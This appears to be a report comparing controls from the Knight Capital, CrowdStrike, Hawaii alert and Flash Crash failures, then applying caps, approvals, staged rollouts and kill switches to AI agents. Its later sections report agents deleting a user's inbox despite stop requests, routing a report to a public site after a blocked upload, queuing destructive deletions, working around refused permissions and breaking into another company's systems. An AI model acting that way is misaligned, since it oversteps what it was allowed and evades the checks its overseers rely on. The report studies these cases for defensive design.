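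Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta says the outage cost it more than $500 million and accuses CrowdStrike of gross negligence for releasing the update without minimal testing or staged deployment. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed most of the case to proceed. The parties were still exchanging evidence in spring 2026, and CrowdStrike has also sued Delta.

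How much CrowdStrike has to pay Delta depends largely on whether Delta can prove gross negligence. Delta's contract limits what CrowdStrike has to pay, and CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to be in the "single-digit millions", according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). If Delta proved $500 million in losses, a $5 million payment would cover 1% of them. Georgia courts generally do not let a company use a contract to escape liability for gross negligence, so proving it could remove the limit.

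Georgia law defines gross negligence as a failure to take even slight care. Delta argues that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error. CrowdStrike's own analysis gives this argument some support, because the fault would have crashed any Windows machine running an affected version of the sensor as soon as the relevant activity occurred. CrowdStrike can reply that it checked the file with the Content Validator and had used the same process for years without such an incident. A jury might find that CrowdStrike was careless but still took slight care.

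The judge has not decided which side is right. At this stage she had to assume that Delta's allegations were true, a standard she called "indulgent", according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. CrowdStrike points to Georgia's economic loss rule, which usually prevents a company from suing outside its contract for purely financial harm. According to CrowdStrike's account of the ruling in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, the gross negligence claim survived partly because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship" between the companies, which courts rarely find in an ordinary business deal.

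Delta's computer trespass claim raises the separate issue of whether a customer has agreed to every update a supplier sends. Delta says it had not enabled automatic updates, according to ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit*. CrowdStrike says the subscription agreement gave it permission to update Delta's systems, according to the aviation news service ch-aviation. Both companies could be right if the setting controlled new versions of the program while the contract allowed new detection rules. A ruling for Delta would push suppliers to ask for consent to each type of update separately.

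A verdict against CrowdStrike could lead customers and insurers to expect staged rollouts as part of a software supplier's minimum care, but the decision of a Georgia trial court would not bind other courts. A settlement would leave no ruling on what care the law requires.

Others who lost money have had less success. A federal court dismissed the shareholders' case in January 2026 because they had not shown that CrowdStrike intended to deceive investors, and they did not appeal. Passengers lost because a federal law that restricts state regulation of airlines also blocked their claims against CrowdStrike. An appeals court upheld that decision on 20 May 2026, and in September a passenger asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*).

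CrowdStrike has paid for only a small part of the damage so far. Its expenses for the outage, after insurance, were about $178 million in the two financial years to January 2026, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, and $18 million in the following quarter. These figures include legal fees but do not appear to include the concessions it offered customers to keep their business. ITPro cites an estimate that the outage cost affected companies $5.4 billion, about 28 times CrowdStrike's combined expenses. Unless Delta wins a large judgment, a supplier's main financial reason to release updates carefully will be the fear of losing customers.

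## Would each reform have stopped the other failures?

None of the reforms would have worked in all four failures. A limit on total output, like the one Knight never connected to its router, comes closest. It could also have limited the spread of CrowdStrike's update and slowed the sell program in the Flash Crash, but it would not have helped in Hawaii, where a single message caused all the harm. These conclusions are inferences. No regulator appears to have tested one failure's remedy on another, and a control that should work in theory can fail in practice.

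### Price bands at Knight

The single-stock circuit breakers that preceded price bands were in force during Knight's failure on 1 August 2012, so part of this test actually happened. They were triggered by a five-minute price move of 10% for S&P 500 and Russell 1000 stocks and 30% for most others, or 50% if the price was below $1, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Changes Relating To Expanding the Pilot Rule* (2011). But the breakers operated only from 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m., as Moise and Flaherty point out, and Knight's router began its unwanted trading at 9:30. At its average rate, it would have built up about $2.2 billion, a third of its final position, before any breaker could act.

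Trading paused in only a few stocks. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak named five in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*, while Financial Advisor's *Knight Market Making Unit Had Technical Issue in Early Swings* reported at least six. Yet the SEC found 37 stocks that moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for most of the trading. The breakers' late start probably explains part of the gap. Many of the stocks also belonged to lesser-known companies and probably had the 30% threshold, and a 10% move spread over 45 minutes would not have triggered breakers that measured moves over five minutes.

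SEC chairman Mary Schapiro said the measures adopted after the Flash Crash had "helped to limit" the impact of Knight's failure, according to the law firm CMS's notice *SEC* (2012). That is fair for other investors but less so for Knight, whose router could go on trading in more than 140 other stocks.

Today's price bands would have done more, because they apply from the opening and are narrower. Shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before, reached $14.76 that morning. Under today's rules, if the stock had opened at $3.50, its first upper band would have been $3.85, and it could not have risen fourfold without a series of pauses or a slow climb. But a stock that rises steadily by 10% over 45 minutes is never much more than 0.5% above its five-minute average, so the bands would not have affected some of the 37 stocks.

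Even on generous assumptions, Knight would have been in serious trouble. Suppose the bands had kept the router out of all 75 stocks in which Knight did more than 20% of the trading and contributed to a price move of more than 5%. That leaves 79 stocks. If Knight's position had been spread evenly, they would have held about half of it:

79 ÷ 154 × $6.65 billion ≈ $3.4 billion.

A program that buys without moving the price would never reach a price band. Exchanges' monitoring for runaway algorithms can miss such a program too. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) reports that one exchange said it could detect an algorithm with a large effect on prices, but not one that slowly accumulated a position.

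### A second person at Knight

A two-person rule could have prevented Knight's failure, provided the second person's job was to check the installation. The SEC said in its order that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could have revealed the missed server and averted the events of 1 August. This is convincing because a second person could easily have seen that seven servers had the new code and one did not.

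Hawaii's rule, however, has the second officer approve an action before it happens. A second Knight technician who was asked only to review the plan to install the code would have approved it, since there was nothing wrong with the plan. To catch the mistake, he would have had to check all eight servers afterwards. A program that compared the servers could have done this just as well, without the risk of a lapse in attention.

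A second person at CrowdStrike would probably have approved the faulty file. The company released it because of a stress test in March, a pass from the Content Validator and the success of four earlier rules of the same type, according to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*. A reviewer would have seen the same results. But according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), none of those four rules had used the 21st field, so their success didn't show that a rule using it would work. To catch the fault, a reviewer would have had to know about the mismatch already or run the file on a real machine.

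In the Flash Crash, a second trader might have asked why the sell program ignored price, but would probably have approved it, because the order was a genuine hedge and the program was an ordinary way to carry it out.

### A trial group for a missile warning

Staged rollout would not work for missile alerts in Hawaii, partly because of the delay. If residents had 12 minutes to take shelter and officials used three of them on a trial, everyone outside the trial group would lose a quarter of their time.

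Even with plenty of time, a staged rollout would not have exposed the false missile alert. Staged rollouts work for software because the first machines to get an update either crash or keep running, which is evidence of whether the update is faulty. People in a trial group for a missile alert could report only that their phones had sounded. They could not have known from the alert whether a missile was coming, because the false alert was identical to a real one.

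HI-EMA's own officers could tell the alert was false because they knew about the drill, so sending each alert to the duty officers' phones a minute before everyone else's might have helped. This would be a pre-release check by people with separate information, and it would still delay the warning by a minute in a real attack. Staged rollout is better suited to the software that sends alerts, since a few counties could use a new version before the rest.

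Knight's staged rollout did not include live orders. If Knight had sent one real order with the reused flag through each of its eight servers on 1 August and then waited, it would have found the faulty server. Knight lost an average of about $2.2 million per order ($460 million ÷ 212 orders), so this trial might have cost a few million dollars at most.

### An output limit for CrowdStrike's updates

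The market access rule caps a broker's total exposure. CrowdStrike's equivalent of exposure would be the number of machines that have received a new file but have not yet been confirmed to still work.

Limiting the speed of the update alone would not have prevented a major outage. If the update service had sent the file to no more than 10,000 machines a minute, up to 780,000 would have received it in the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it, which is 9% of the actual number.

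Suppose instead that the service could have at most 50,000 unconfirmed machines at a time, and that each machine had to report back ten minutes after installing the file. On 19 July 2024, the service would have reached that limit in under 30 seconds. Crashed machines could not report back, so the service would have stopped there, at about 0.6% of the machines that actually failed, even if nobody knew about the 21st field.

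With a fixed limit, a good file would take more than a day to reach 8.5 million machines, which is too slow for a company that releases several updates a day. But if the limit doubled after every successful batch, the eighth and last batch would receive the file 70 minutes after the first. Such an output limit is a staged rollout that stops by default. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists "additional deployment layers and acceptance checks" as complete. These could serve the same purpose if the company counts a machine that doesn't report back as a failure.

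In the Flash Crash, the sell program had such a limit, but it was set at 9% of recent volume and so rose as trading surged. A fixed cap of 1,000 contracts a minute would have spread the sale over 75 minutes instead of about 20. A limit should therefore be a fixed number or depend on something the failure cannot inflate, such as the average volume of earlier days. The market access rule would not have helped, since it covers securities and not futures. A credit limit would probably have allowed the sale anyway, because it was a genuine hedge.

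### Limits on any action and repairs to one fault

An output limit is triggered by what an action does, such as how much money it commits or how many machines stop responding, so it works whatever the cause, even if nobody understands the fault. A repair tied to the cause checks for one particular error. CrowdStrike's comparison of field counts, for example, will catch the next mismatch but no other kind of error.

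Knight had relied on repairs of this second kind. After test data caused a trading loss in October 2011, it restricted the system involved to market hours, made it stop quoting after a completed trade, and added a line to a checklist. The SEC concluded that Knight had "reacted to the events narrowly". The halt on quoting was a sound automatic control, but Knight installed it only on the system that had just failed. Another trading group at the firm automatically shut down some strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, so Knight already knew how to build the control that its router lacked.

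The Chicago Fed suggested four controls that might have contained Knight's loss: a cap on the number of orders sent in a given period, a kill switch, a limit on positions during the day, and a limit on losses. None of these controls depends on what caused the loss.

The table sorts the main reforms by the point at which they act. The last column leaves out the failure each reform was meant to address.

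| Control point | Reform | Binding or voluntary | Independent of the cause or tied to it | Other failures it might have limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to originate | Federal authority over missile alerts | Binding | Tied to one type of alert | None |
| Pre-release check | Hawaii's two-person rule | Binding on HI-EMA's staff, voluntary for most other agencies | Independent, if the second person can see the fault | Knight, if the check covered every server |
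| Pre-release check | CrowdStrike's comparison of field counts | Voluntary | Tied | None |
| Staged rollout | CrowdStrike's gradual release of content updates | Voluntary at first, now a condition of Microsoft's program | Independent | Knight, if each stage used live orders |
| Automatic halt | Price bands | Binding | Independent | Knight, in part |
| Automatic halt | Credit and capital limits in the market access rule | Binding | Independent | CrowdStrike, if the limit counted machines |
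| Recall | Fixed thresholds for cancelling trades | Binding | Independent | Knight, in six stocks |
| Recall | Hawaii's correction templates | Voluntary | Independent | None |
| Recall | Microsoft's quick machine recovery | Voluntary | Independent | None |

Requiring permission works poorly as a safeguard because the people who started all four actions were allowed to do so. Most of the binding controls that work regardless of the cause are in finance, where a regulator can impose them and the effect can be tracked continuously in money and prices. An alert's effect can't be tracked this way, so Hawaii relies heavily on checks beforehand and corrections afterwards.

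A control that doesn't depend on the cause of a failure will also stop actions that have nothing wrong with them. A test for mismatched fields delays almost nothing, so CrowdStrike was right to add one, but it would be a mistake to add only that kind of test.

### Why each recall failed or came late

Knight, HI-EMA and CrowdStrike all tried to undo their mistakes, and each got stuck at a different point.

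Knight's staff removed the new code before they knew that the fault was in the old version. Going back to the last version that worked is usually sensible, and a colleague who shared their wrong diagnosis would have approved it, so having a second person check the removal might not have helped.

Knight could not take back most of its trades either. That afternoon, the New York Stock Exchange announced that it would cancel trades in only six stocks, and only trades priced at least 30% away from the opening price, as Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak reported. The exchange was applying the rules for cancelling trades that were adopted after the Flash Crash. Schapiro later said there was no concrete plan to change those rules because of Knight, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Wider cancellations would have rescued Knight at the expense of those who had traded with it in good faith.

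At HI-EMA, by contrast, staff understood the mistake and had a channel that still worked, but they had no message ready to send. CrowdStrike had a good file ready, but the crashed machines could not download it.

Each organisation's remedy would have been little use to the others. A prepared message would not have reached the computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage, and a recovery mode for those computers would not have given Hawaii a correction to send. Knight most needed a kill switch, but in Hawaii stopping the alert did not tell anyone that it was false. To recall an action, an organisation has to be able to stop it before diagnosing the fault, replace it with a tested version or message, and reach the recipients by a route that the failure cannot block. It can only find out whether it can do all of this by rehearsing.

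### Are four famous failures a fair sample?

One objection to this comparison is that these four cases are famous because their controls failed. Suppose several software companies produce 300 faulty updates in a year. Ordinary tests catch 270, releasing updates to a small group of customers first exposes 29 more, and one reaches every customer. If newspapers report only that last one, anyone who studies it alone would conclude that testing is useless, although testing stopped 90% of the faulty updates.

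The objection is a good one, and it weakens any claim about how often each control works. It has less effect on the narrower claim that a repair designed for one fault will miss a different fault, because that claim follows from how the repair works.

The Chicago Fed also gathered some evidence from outside the famous cases by interviewing more than 30 technology vendors and people at brokers, trading firms, exchanges and clearing houses. Every exchange, two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms and two of the four clearing brokers had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. The researchers found no clear pattern in the causes, which favours controls that work whatever the cause. One firm added more checks after its first runaway algorithm, then had a second because someone introduced a new bug while fixing the old one. But the sample was small, the interviews date from 2012,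 and the published summary omits the size of each incident and what stopped it.

Better data would cover every near miss, including the harmless ones. For each, a company would record how many orders, machines or people the action reached, how long it took someone to notice, and which control, if any, stopped it. The company would also have to count how many sound actions each control delayed or blocked.

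Price bands come closest to meeting this standard. When the SEC made them permanent, the exchanges agreed to publish statistics on their operation every quarter. Such statistics can reveal drawbacks that a study of disasters would miss. Moise and Flaherty found more than two million straddle states in smaller stocks during less than four months of the pilot. Most ended within five minutes, but more than 8,000 lasted longer.

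CrowdStrike could publish similar figures for the updates it withdraws after the first stage, and FEMA could do so for alerts that a second officer refuses to approve. If those figures showed that simple, specific tests catch nearly every error and that broad limits mostly interrupt good updates, the case for broad limits would weaken but not disappear, because an error that gets past the tests can still reach millions of machines.

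## Which of these controls could be applied to AI agents?

All of these controls could be applied to AI agents in some form, but some would work much better than others. Caps on an agent's actions would work best, provided that something outside the agent enforces them and the harm comes in units that a program can count. Human approval, which many agent products rely on, has done badly when researchers have measured how well it works.

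*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares training an agent to behave well with teaching people to drive. Roads also need traffic lights and speed cameras, which work on badly taught drivers too. The controls in this section are like those lights and cameras, because they don't rely on the agent being well trained.

### Caps that the agent cannot change

A broker's pre-trade limit could be applied to AI agents as a cap on how much an agent may spend, send or delete, enforced by whoever gives it access. Instructing the agent to stay within a limit is not a substitute, because it may not comply. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

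*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions with enforced limits for language models trading in a simulated market. Without either, Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions, meaning one of its orders filled another. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30. A filter that rejected such orders necessarily reduced it to zero, so that result doesn't measure how carefully the model was trading.

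The same simulator reproduces the gap in Knight's defences. A filter that checks each order separately rejects an order for 60 lots but accepts six orders for 10 lots each at the same price. A cap on the total prevents this. Sonnet's completed two-sided trading fell by about 15% with all the filters on, but the cap on the total caused only 9 of the 89 rejections. Most came from a limit on how many price levels the model could quote at once. In this one simulated market, the cap on the total did little to reduce trading.

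An operator can enforce a cap only at a point that all of the agent's actions pass through. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes such a gateway for a company's use of language models. It applies rate limits and budgets for people and workflows, and blocks a request as soon as any limit is reached. If one family of models reaches its cap, employees can keep working with others. This gateway controls what the company spends on models, but one in front of a payment or email system could work the same way.

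An agent in a loop that spends a few cents on each attempt can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets. The cases come from public reports of problems, so they cannot show how common overruns are.

### A refund agent with three limits

Suppose an online shop lets an agent issue refunds, and its payment system enforces three limits:

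- It rejects any refund above $500.
- It holds any refund above $100 until an employee approves it.
- It halts the agent when another refund would take the past hour's total above $5,000, and only an employee can restart it.

The agent misreads a new returns policy and starts sending $100 to past customers, 20 of them a minute. None of these refunds needs approval. Nobody notices for 45 minutes, the same delay as at Knight. Without the hourly limit, the shop loses

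20 refunds × 45 minutes × $100 = $90,000.

With the limit, the agent stops after 50 refunds, or two and a half minutes, and the shop loses $5,000.

Suppose the agent also requests $500 refunds, and a tired employee approves four a minute without reading them. With no hourly limit, that would add another $90,000 in 45 minutes. The limit counts approved refunds too, so it still stops the agent at $5,000, now after 75 seconds.

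| Largest loss | Without the hourly limit | With the hourly limit |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic refunds, noticed after 45 minutes | $90,000 | $5,000 |
| Automatic and carelessly approved refunds, noticed after 45 minutes | $180,000 | $5,000 |
| Automatic refunds, unnoticed for eight hours overnight | $960,000 | $5,000 |

The restart rule matters most overnight. If the system only blocked refunds until the hour had passed, the agent could refund $5,000 in each of the eight hours, or $40,000 in total.

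These figures depend on the payment system counting correctly, which is harder when several copies of an agent share a limit. Suppose refunds have reached $4,900 and ten copies check the total at the same moment. Each finds that one more $100 refund is within the limit and issues it, so the total reaches $5,900. In an experiment by Khan, agents that drew on one budget without coordination overspent in all 30 trials, while a counter that made them take turns prevented overspending every time.

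An agent may also hand work to other agents. If the shop's agent starts ten helpers and each gets a fresh $5,000 limit, the largest possible loss is at least $50,000. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for building agents, takes a helper's allowance out of the budget of the agent that started it. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent's budget could grow when it handed work on. The developers fixed this in the next version, but the bug shows that the software enforcing a limit also needs testing.

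The hourly limit will sometimes stop valid refunds. If the shop normally pays out $1,200 an hour, the limit makes no difference. But if it recalls a faulty product and 200 customers an hour each claim $60, the agent halts after 83 refunds, about 25 minutes into the hour. An employee would have to raise the limit and remember to lower it again. FINRA has found that some brokers have no reliable way to lower their limits after raising them.

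### Harm that does not come in dollars

A dollar limit suits refunds because they are measured in dollars and go through one payment system. It also suits trading, where positions have a dollar value and orders reach the market through a few exchanges. Many agents take actions that have no dollar value and go through several systems, such as editing code, sending emails, deleting files and changing access rights. One email with the customer database attached could do more harm than five hundred edits to a draft. The shop's $5,000 limit would not count 10,000 emails wrongly telling customers that their refunds had been refused.

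*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes that the infrastructure operator give each resource a harm score from 0 to 1 and each agent a maximum total. Helper agents inherit the amount already used, so an agent cannot reset its budget by delegating. The arithmetic works, but the scores are judgments, and a customer database scored too low would have little protection. Separate hourly caps for each type of action would be easier to set and check, for example 50 outside emails, 20 deletions and $5,000 in refunds.

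The other difficulty is that an agent can have many routes to outside systems, and any tool that bypasses its gateway also bypasses the checks there. Knight had the same kind of gap, because its router created the unwanted orders after the last effective check. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping agents in a controlled environment, where they reach outside data only through vetted gateways and people verify outputs before they affect real systems. This would give an operator something like a broker's connection to an exchange, but it would make the agent less useful for any task that needs the open web.

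### Limits set by the shared service

The nearest equivalent of a price band is a limit that a shared service, such as an email provider or payment network, applies to all its users. A company can cap its own agents, but only the service can add up the actions of agents from many companies. This matters when each agent stays within its own limits but their combined actions cause harm.

Several researchers use the Flash Crash to explain the risks of AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the crash as a feedback loop among trading algorithms and suggests that fast-moving AI agents could make such instability more common. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues warn that a crash in a market of AI agents could spill over into the human economy. They want limits set beforehand because people will often be unable to supervise agents in real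 time.

If a company's accounts normally delete 200 files in five minutes, a file-storage service could apply the idea by pausing deletions at 2,000 and asking an administrator to confirm. The service should calculate the normal figure from earlier days, so that the runaway deletions cannot raise it.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a price carries more information than a count of actions. When a stock trading at $40 suddenly trades at $20, something is probably wrong with the trade. A service can similarly detect an unusual number of emails, but the count would not reveal a single ordinary-looking email that discloses a secret.

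A pause would also stop the company's human employees from deleting files, unless the service could tell employees from agents. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents, which a service could suspend without interrupting human users. There would have to be an incentive to use these channels, since agents are getting better at using ordinary websites and could use those instead. The researchers propose higher rate limits as one incentive, but this would partly defeat the purpose if the service wanted the channel to slow agents down.

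It is also unclear who would set these limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation controls every agent, several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. US stock trading resembles the shared platform, because the exchanges and FINRA wrote one price-band plan and the SEC made it binding. Email and the web have no obvious equivalent to this arrangement.

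### Which actions need a second person?

Under a two-person rule for agents, a person must approve an action before it takes effect, and the agent must not be able to grant that approval. In *Concordat*, for example, the model can request approval, but only an approver supplied by the application can give it.

The rule makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo, and many agent actions are of this kind. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that agents can use into five classes of reversibility. Of the 203 tools that do more than read information, it puts 115 (57%) in the least reversible class, which includes tools that deliver content to outsiders. These are draft ratings made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. Almost all the others moved to a less reversible class, so 57% may be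 too low.

An exchange can cancel some mistaken trades, even if this hurts the traders on the other side. A company that emails a confidential file to the wrong person can ask for its deletion, but the person may have read it. According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration requires that someone recorded the previous state in full, that the agent or its user can restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

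Even a private file can fail this test. In one of their experiments, restoring a saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased work that another writer had added since. Chan and colleagues also warn that easy reversal may make developers and users less careful about what their agents do.

### Do people read what they approve?

People asked to approve an AI agent's actions mostly fail to reject dangerous ones, according to the largest test so far. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 143 times (13.6%). They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

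In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence that they approve requests without reading them, because most requests are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, so they are evidently reading the plans, though their objections may have nothing to do with safety.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was promoting an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where none of their own files were at risk.

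Reports from real users nevertheless support the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. Some reports had both problems.

People did better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. They saw only 18 requests, each in plain language, and should have refused more than a third, so they had good reason to keep reading. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable,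 partly because an unwanted lounge pass differs from a dangerous command.

Another group in the experiment set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the agent then asked about the seven excessive actions, they approved two-thirds of the requests. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so the comparison was not fully random.

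Adding a human to an automated reviewer may help less than expected. In Anthropic's study, the automated reviewer blocked 937 of 1,053 commands, and the testers blocked only six of the 116 it missed. If people and software had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of them.

A second person is more useful when requests are rare and the person has information that doesn't come from the agent. The shop could set its approval threshold so that employees review ten refunds a day instead of 300. It could also show them the customer's order from its own database instead of the agent's summary.

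### Releasing agents in stages

A company can give a new model, tool or permission to a few agents first. Anthropic released its automated reviewer this way. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for individual and Team customers, while large companies had to switch it on themselves and got more time to review the change. An agent can also work in stages, for instance by deleting 10 of 5,000 files and then waiting for someone to check the result.

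Staged rollout is less suited to agents than to CrowdStrike's update because their failures can be harder to detect. A crashed computer stops reporting, but an agent that has deleted the wrong files may report that it finished its task. Agents also vary from one run to the next. When Yan had a language model label ten difficult tools ten times each, five of the tools received different action labels in different runs.

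Rare faults therefore need a large first group. Suppose a new version does something harmful once in 1,000 tasks, and the first group completes 500. The chance that the fault does not appear at all is

0.999^500 ≈ 61%.

The group would have to complete about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and someone would still have to notice it. The first stage should also be limited to actions the company can undo, because otherwise the test itself may cause the damage.

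### Kill switches

A kill switch for an agent has to cancel its waiting actions and revoke its access. Asking the agent to stop is not enough, as the researcher whose emails were disappearing found. Asking may also be too slow. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed academic designs for trading with language models, including one system that took more than four minutes to make a decision. In that time, Knight's router would have built up a $600 million position at its average rate. Some of the designs reviewed specified risk limits but no automatic stop.

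*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recommends that once many agents trade the same stock, an agent that breaches a limit should stop trading but keep its position. If agents sold their positions automatically at their limits, each sale could lower the price and push another agent past its limit.

An operator also needs a list of everything the agent has started, including helpers, scheduled jobs and queued commands. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. If it had missed them, a switch that stopped only the agent might have left the deletions in the queue.

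Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause damage. A broker that cancels its open orders still knows what it owns, but an agent that stops while moving customer records to a new database may leave some in the old one, some in the new one and some in both. Before such a job starts, the company should plan how to finish or reverse it.

### Knowing whose agent it is

Exchanges know which broker is responsible for each order, and EU trading firms must know which algorithm sent it. But on many websites, an agent's actions appear under its user's account. Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each running agent, which could link the agent to a responsible person or company and to any helper agents it starts.

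Other controls depend on identification, although it does not block anything itself. If a payment network limits each agent to $5,000 an hour, a company with 20 apparently unrelated agents can move $100,000 in that time. If the network can trace the agents to one company, it can count them together and suspend them all at once.

Exchanges can require this because they accept orders only through registered members. The open internet has no equivalent restriction, and a general identity requirement could expose whistleblowers and others who need anonymity. One possible compromise is for a trusted intermediary to hold the name and reveal it only in certain circumstances. Labels certifying an agent's safety would also need scrutiny. Chan and colleagues cite research on TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, showing that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified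 ones.

### Agents that look for a way around

One possible objection is that market controls are designed for malfunctions. Knight's router repeated the same mistake and would not have tried another route if a limit had blocked it, whereas an AI agent with a task to complete may look for a way around the limit.

There is some evidence that AI agents work around obstacles and restrictions. When an upload of a report to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, an agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated reviewer blocked it. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused an agent several permissions, and the agent then continued with a different approach. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that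 hosts AI models, according to reports by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR.

The objection is sound for limits that cover only one route. If the shop caps refunds but lets the agent issue unlimited store credit, the agent can give customers credit instead and cost the shop just as much. The cap should cover the combined total of refunds, credit and discounts.

Financial regulators have always dealt with deliberate misconduct, such as spoofers deceiving other traders, as well as malfunctions. The market access rule forbids a broker to rely on filters that its customer can adjust. The same principle suits AI agents well, since a limit does not constrain an agent that can edit it or has a password that lets it do so.

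Surveillance after the event is a weaker defence against evasion. Nandi and colleagues used search programs to look for profitable ways of splitting orders, and found some that triggered none of the simulator's conduct rules. A detector trained on trading data caught all 2,400 evasive sessions they tested, but also flagged 15% of a large legitimate trader's sessions. When asked to design such schemes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused in all 240 rounds, but the researchers point out that these refusals do not limit what a person or a search program can find.

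An agent looking for a way around one limit will often run into others, so repeated refusals are a useful warning sign, one that a broken order router would not give. Claude Code already counts refusals and, after three in a row or 20 in a session, goes back to asking the user to approve each action. But human reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test, so a full halt until someone has read the agent's log would be safer. This would interrupt some legitimate work, but probably not much. At Gusto, a company that uses the automated reviewer, only about 10% of sessions include any blocked actions.

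## What do existing rules already require of AI agents?

Existing rules are most demanding for AI agents that trade. Stock orders an agent sends through a US broker-dealer must pass the same filters as orders from a person or any other program. Outside finance, the new AI laws mainly cover uses that legislators consider risky and companies that build the largest models. These laws require tests, plans and incident reports, but they don't limit how much an agent may do before someone checks it.

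### Agents with brokerage accounts

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts. WSB-TV's *Is agentic trading safe?* lists similar products from Public, SoFi and Coinbase, all launched since March. About 150,000 Robinhood customers have opened accounts for agents, according to *Sztuczna inteligencja będzie zarządzać kontami tradingowymi u klientów Robinhooda* in the Polish newspaper Parkiet.

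The market access rule covers every order that a broker sends to an exchange, whether a person or a program chose it, although it does not mention AI. Neither the customer's agent nor the company that built it may adjust the broker's filters. FINRA recommends that the controls apply to all order flow and all trading sessions, which gives brokers little basis for treating agents' orders differently.

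These filters protect the broker and the market better than they protect the customer. Suppose a customer moves $5,000 into an agent's account and tells the agent to buy $500 of shares in a small drug company. The agent adds a zero and spends the whole $5,000. The broker's filters wouldn't block this order, because it is small, correctly priced and fully paid for.

The filters may also miss many agents making the same choice. If 150,000 agents read the same news and each buys $1,000 of one stock, they buy $150 million in total, although every customer is within the limit. Price bands would slow the resulting jump in price.

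Some platforms have added their own limits. Coinbase lets users cap trade size and spending. Robinhood's agents can use only the money in a separate account, which caps the total. In the newer version that runs inside Robinhood's app, customers approve each trade by default but can switch approval off, Parkiet reported. Robinhood chose these safeguards and could presumably loosen them.

### What financial regulators have said

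FINRA has told brokers that its rules are technology-neutral and already apply to AI. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, lists risks of agents, including acting without human approval, exceeding the user's authority and taking steps that nobody can later trace. Firms "may wish to consider" where to involve a person, how to record an agent's actions and how to restrict them. A broker that did none of this would not automatically break a rule, but examiners could ask whether its supervision was reasonable.

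In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert named trade execution agents among the types of AI agent that firms were beginning to explore. The post created no new requirements. Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) dates it to 27 January.

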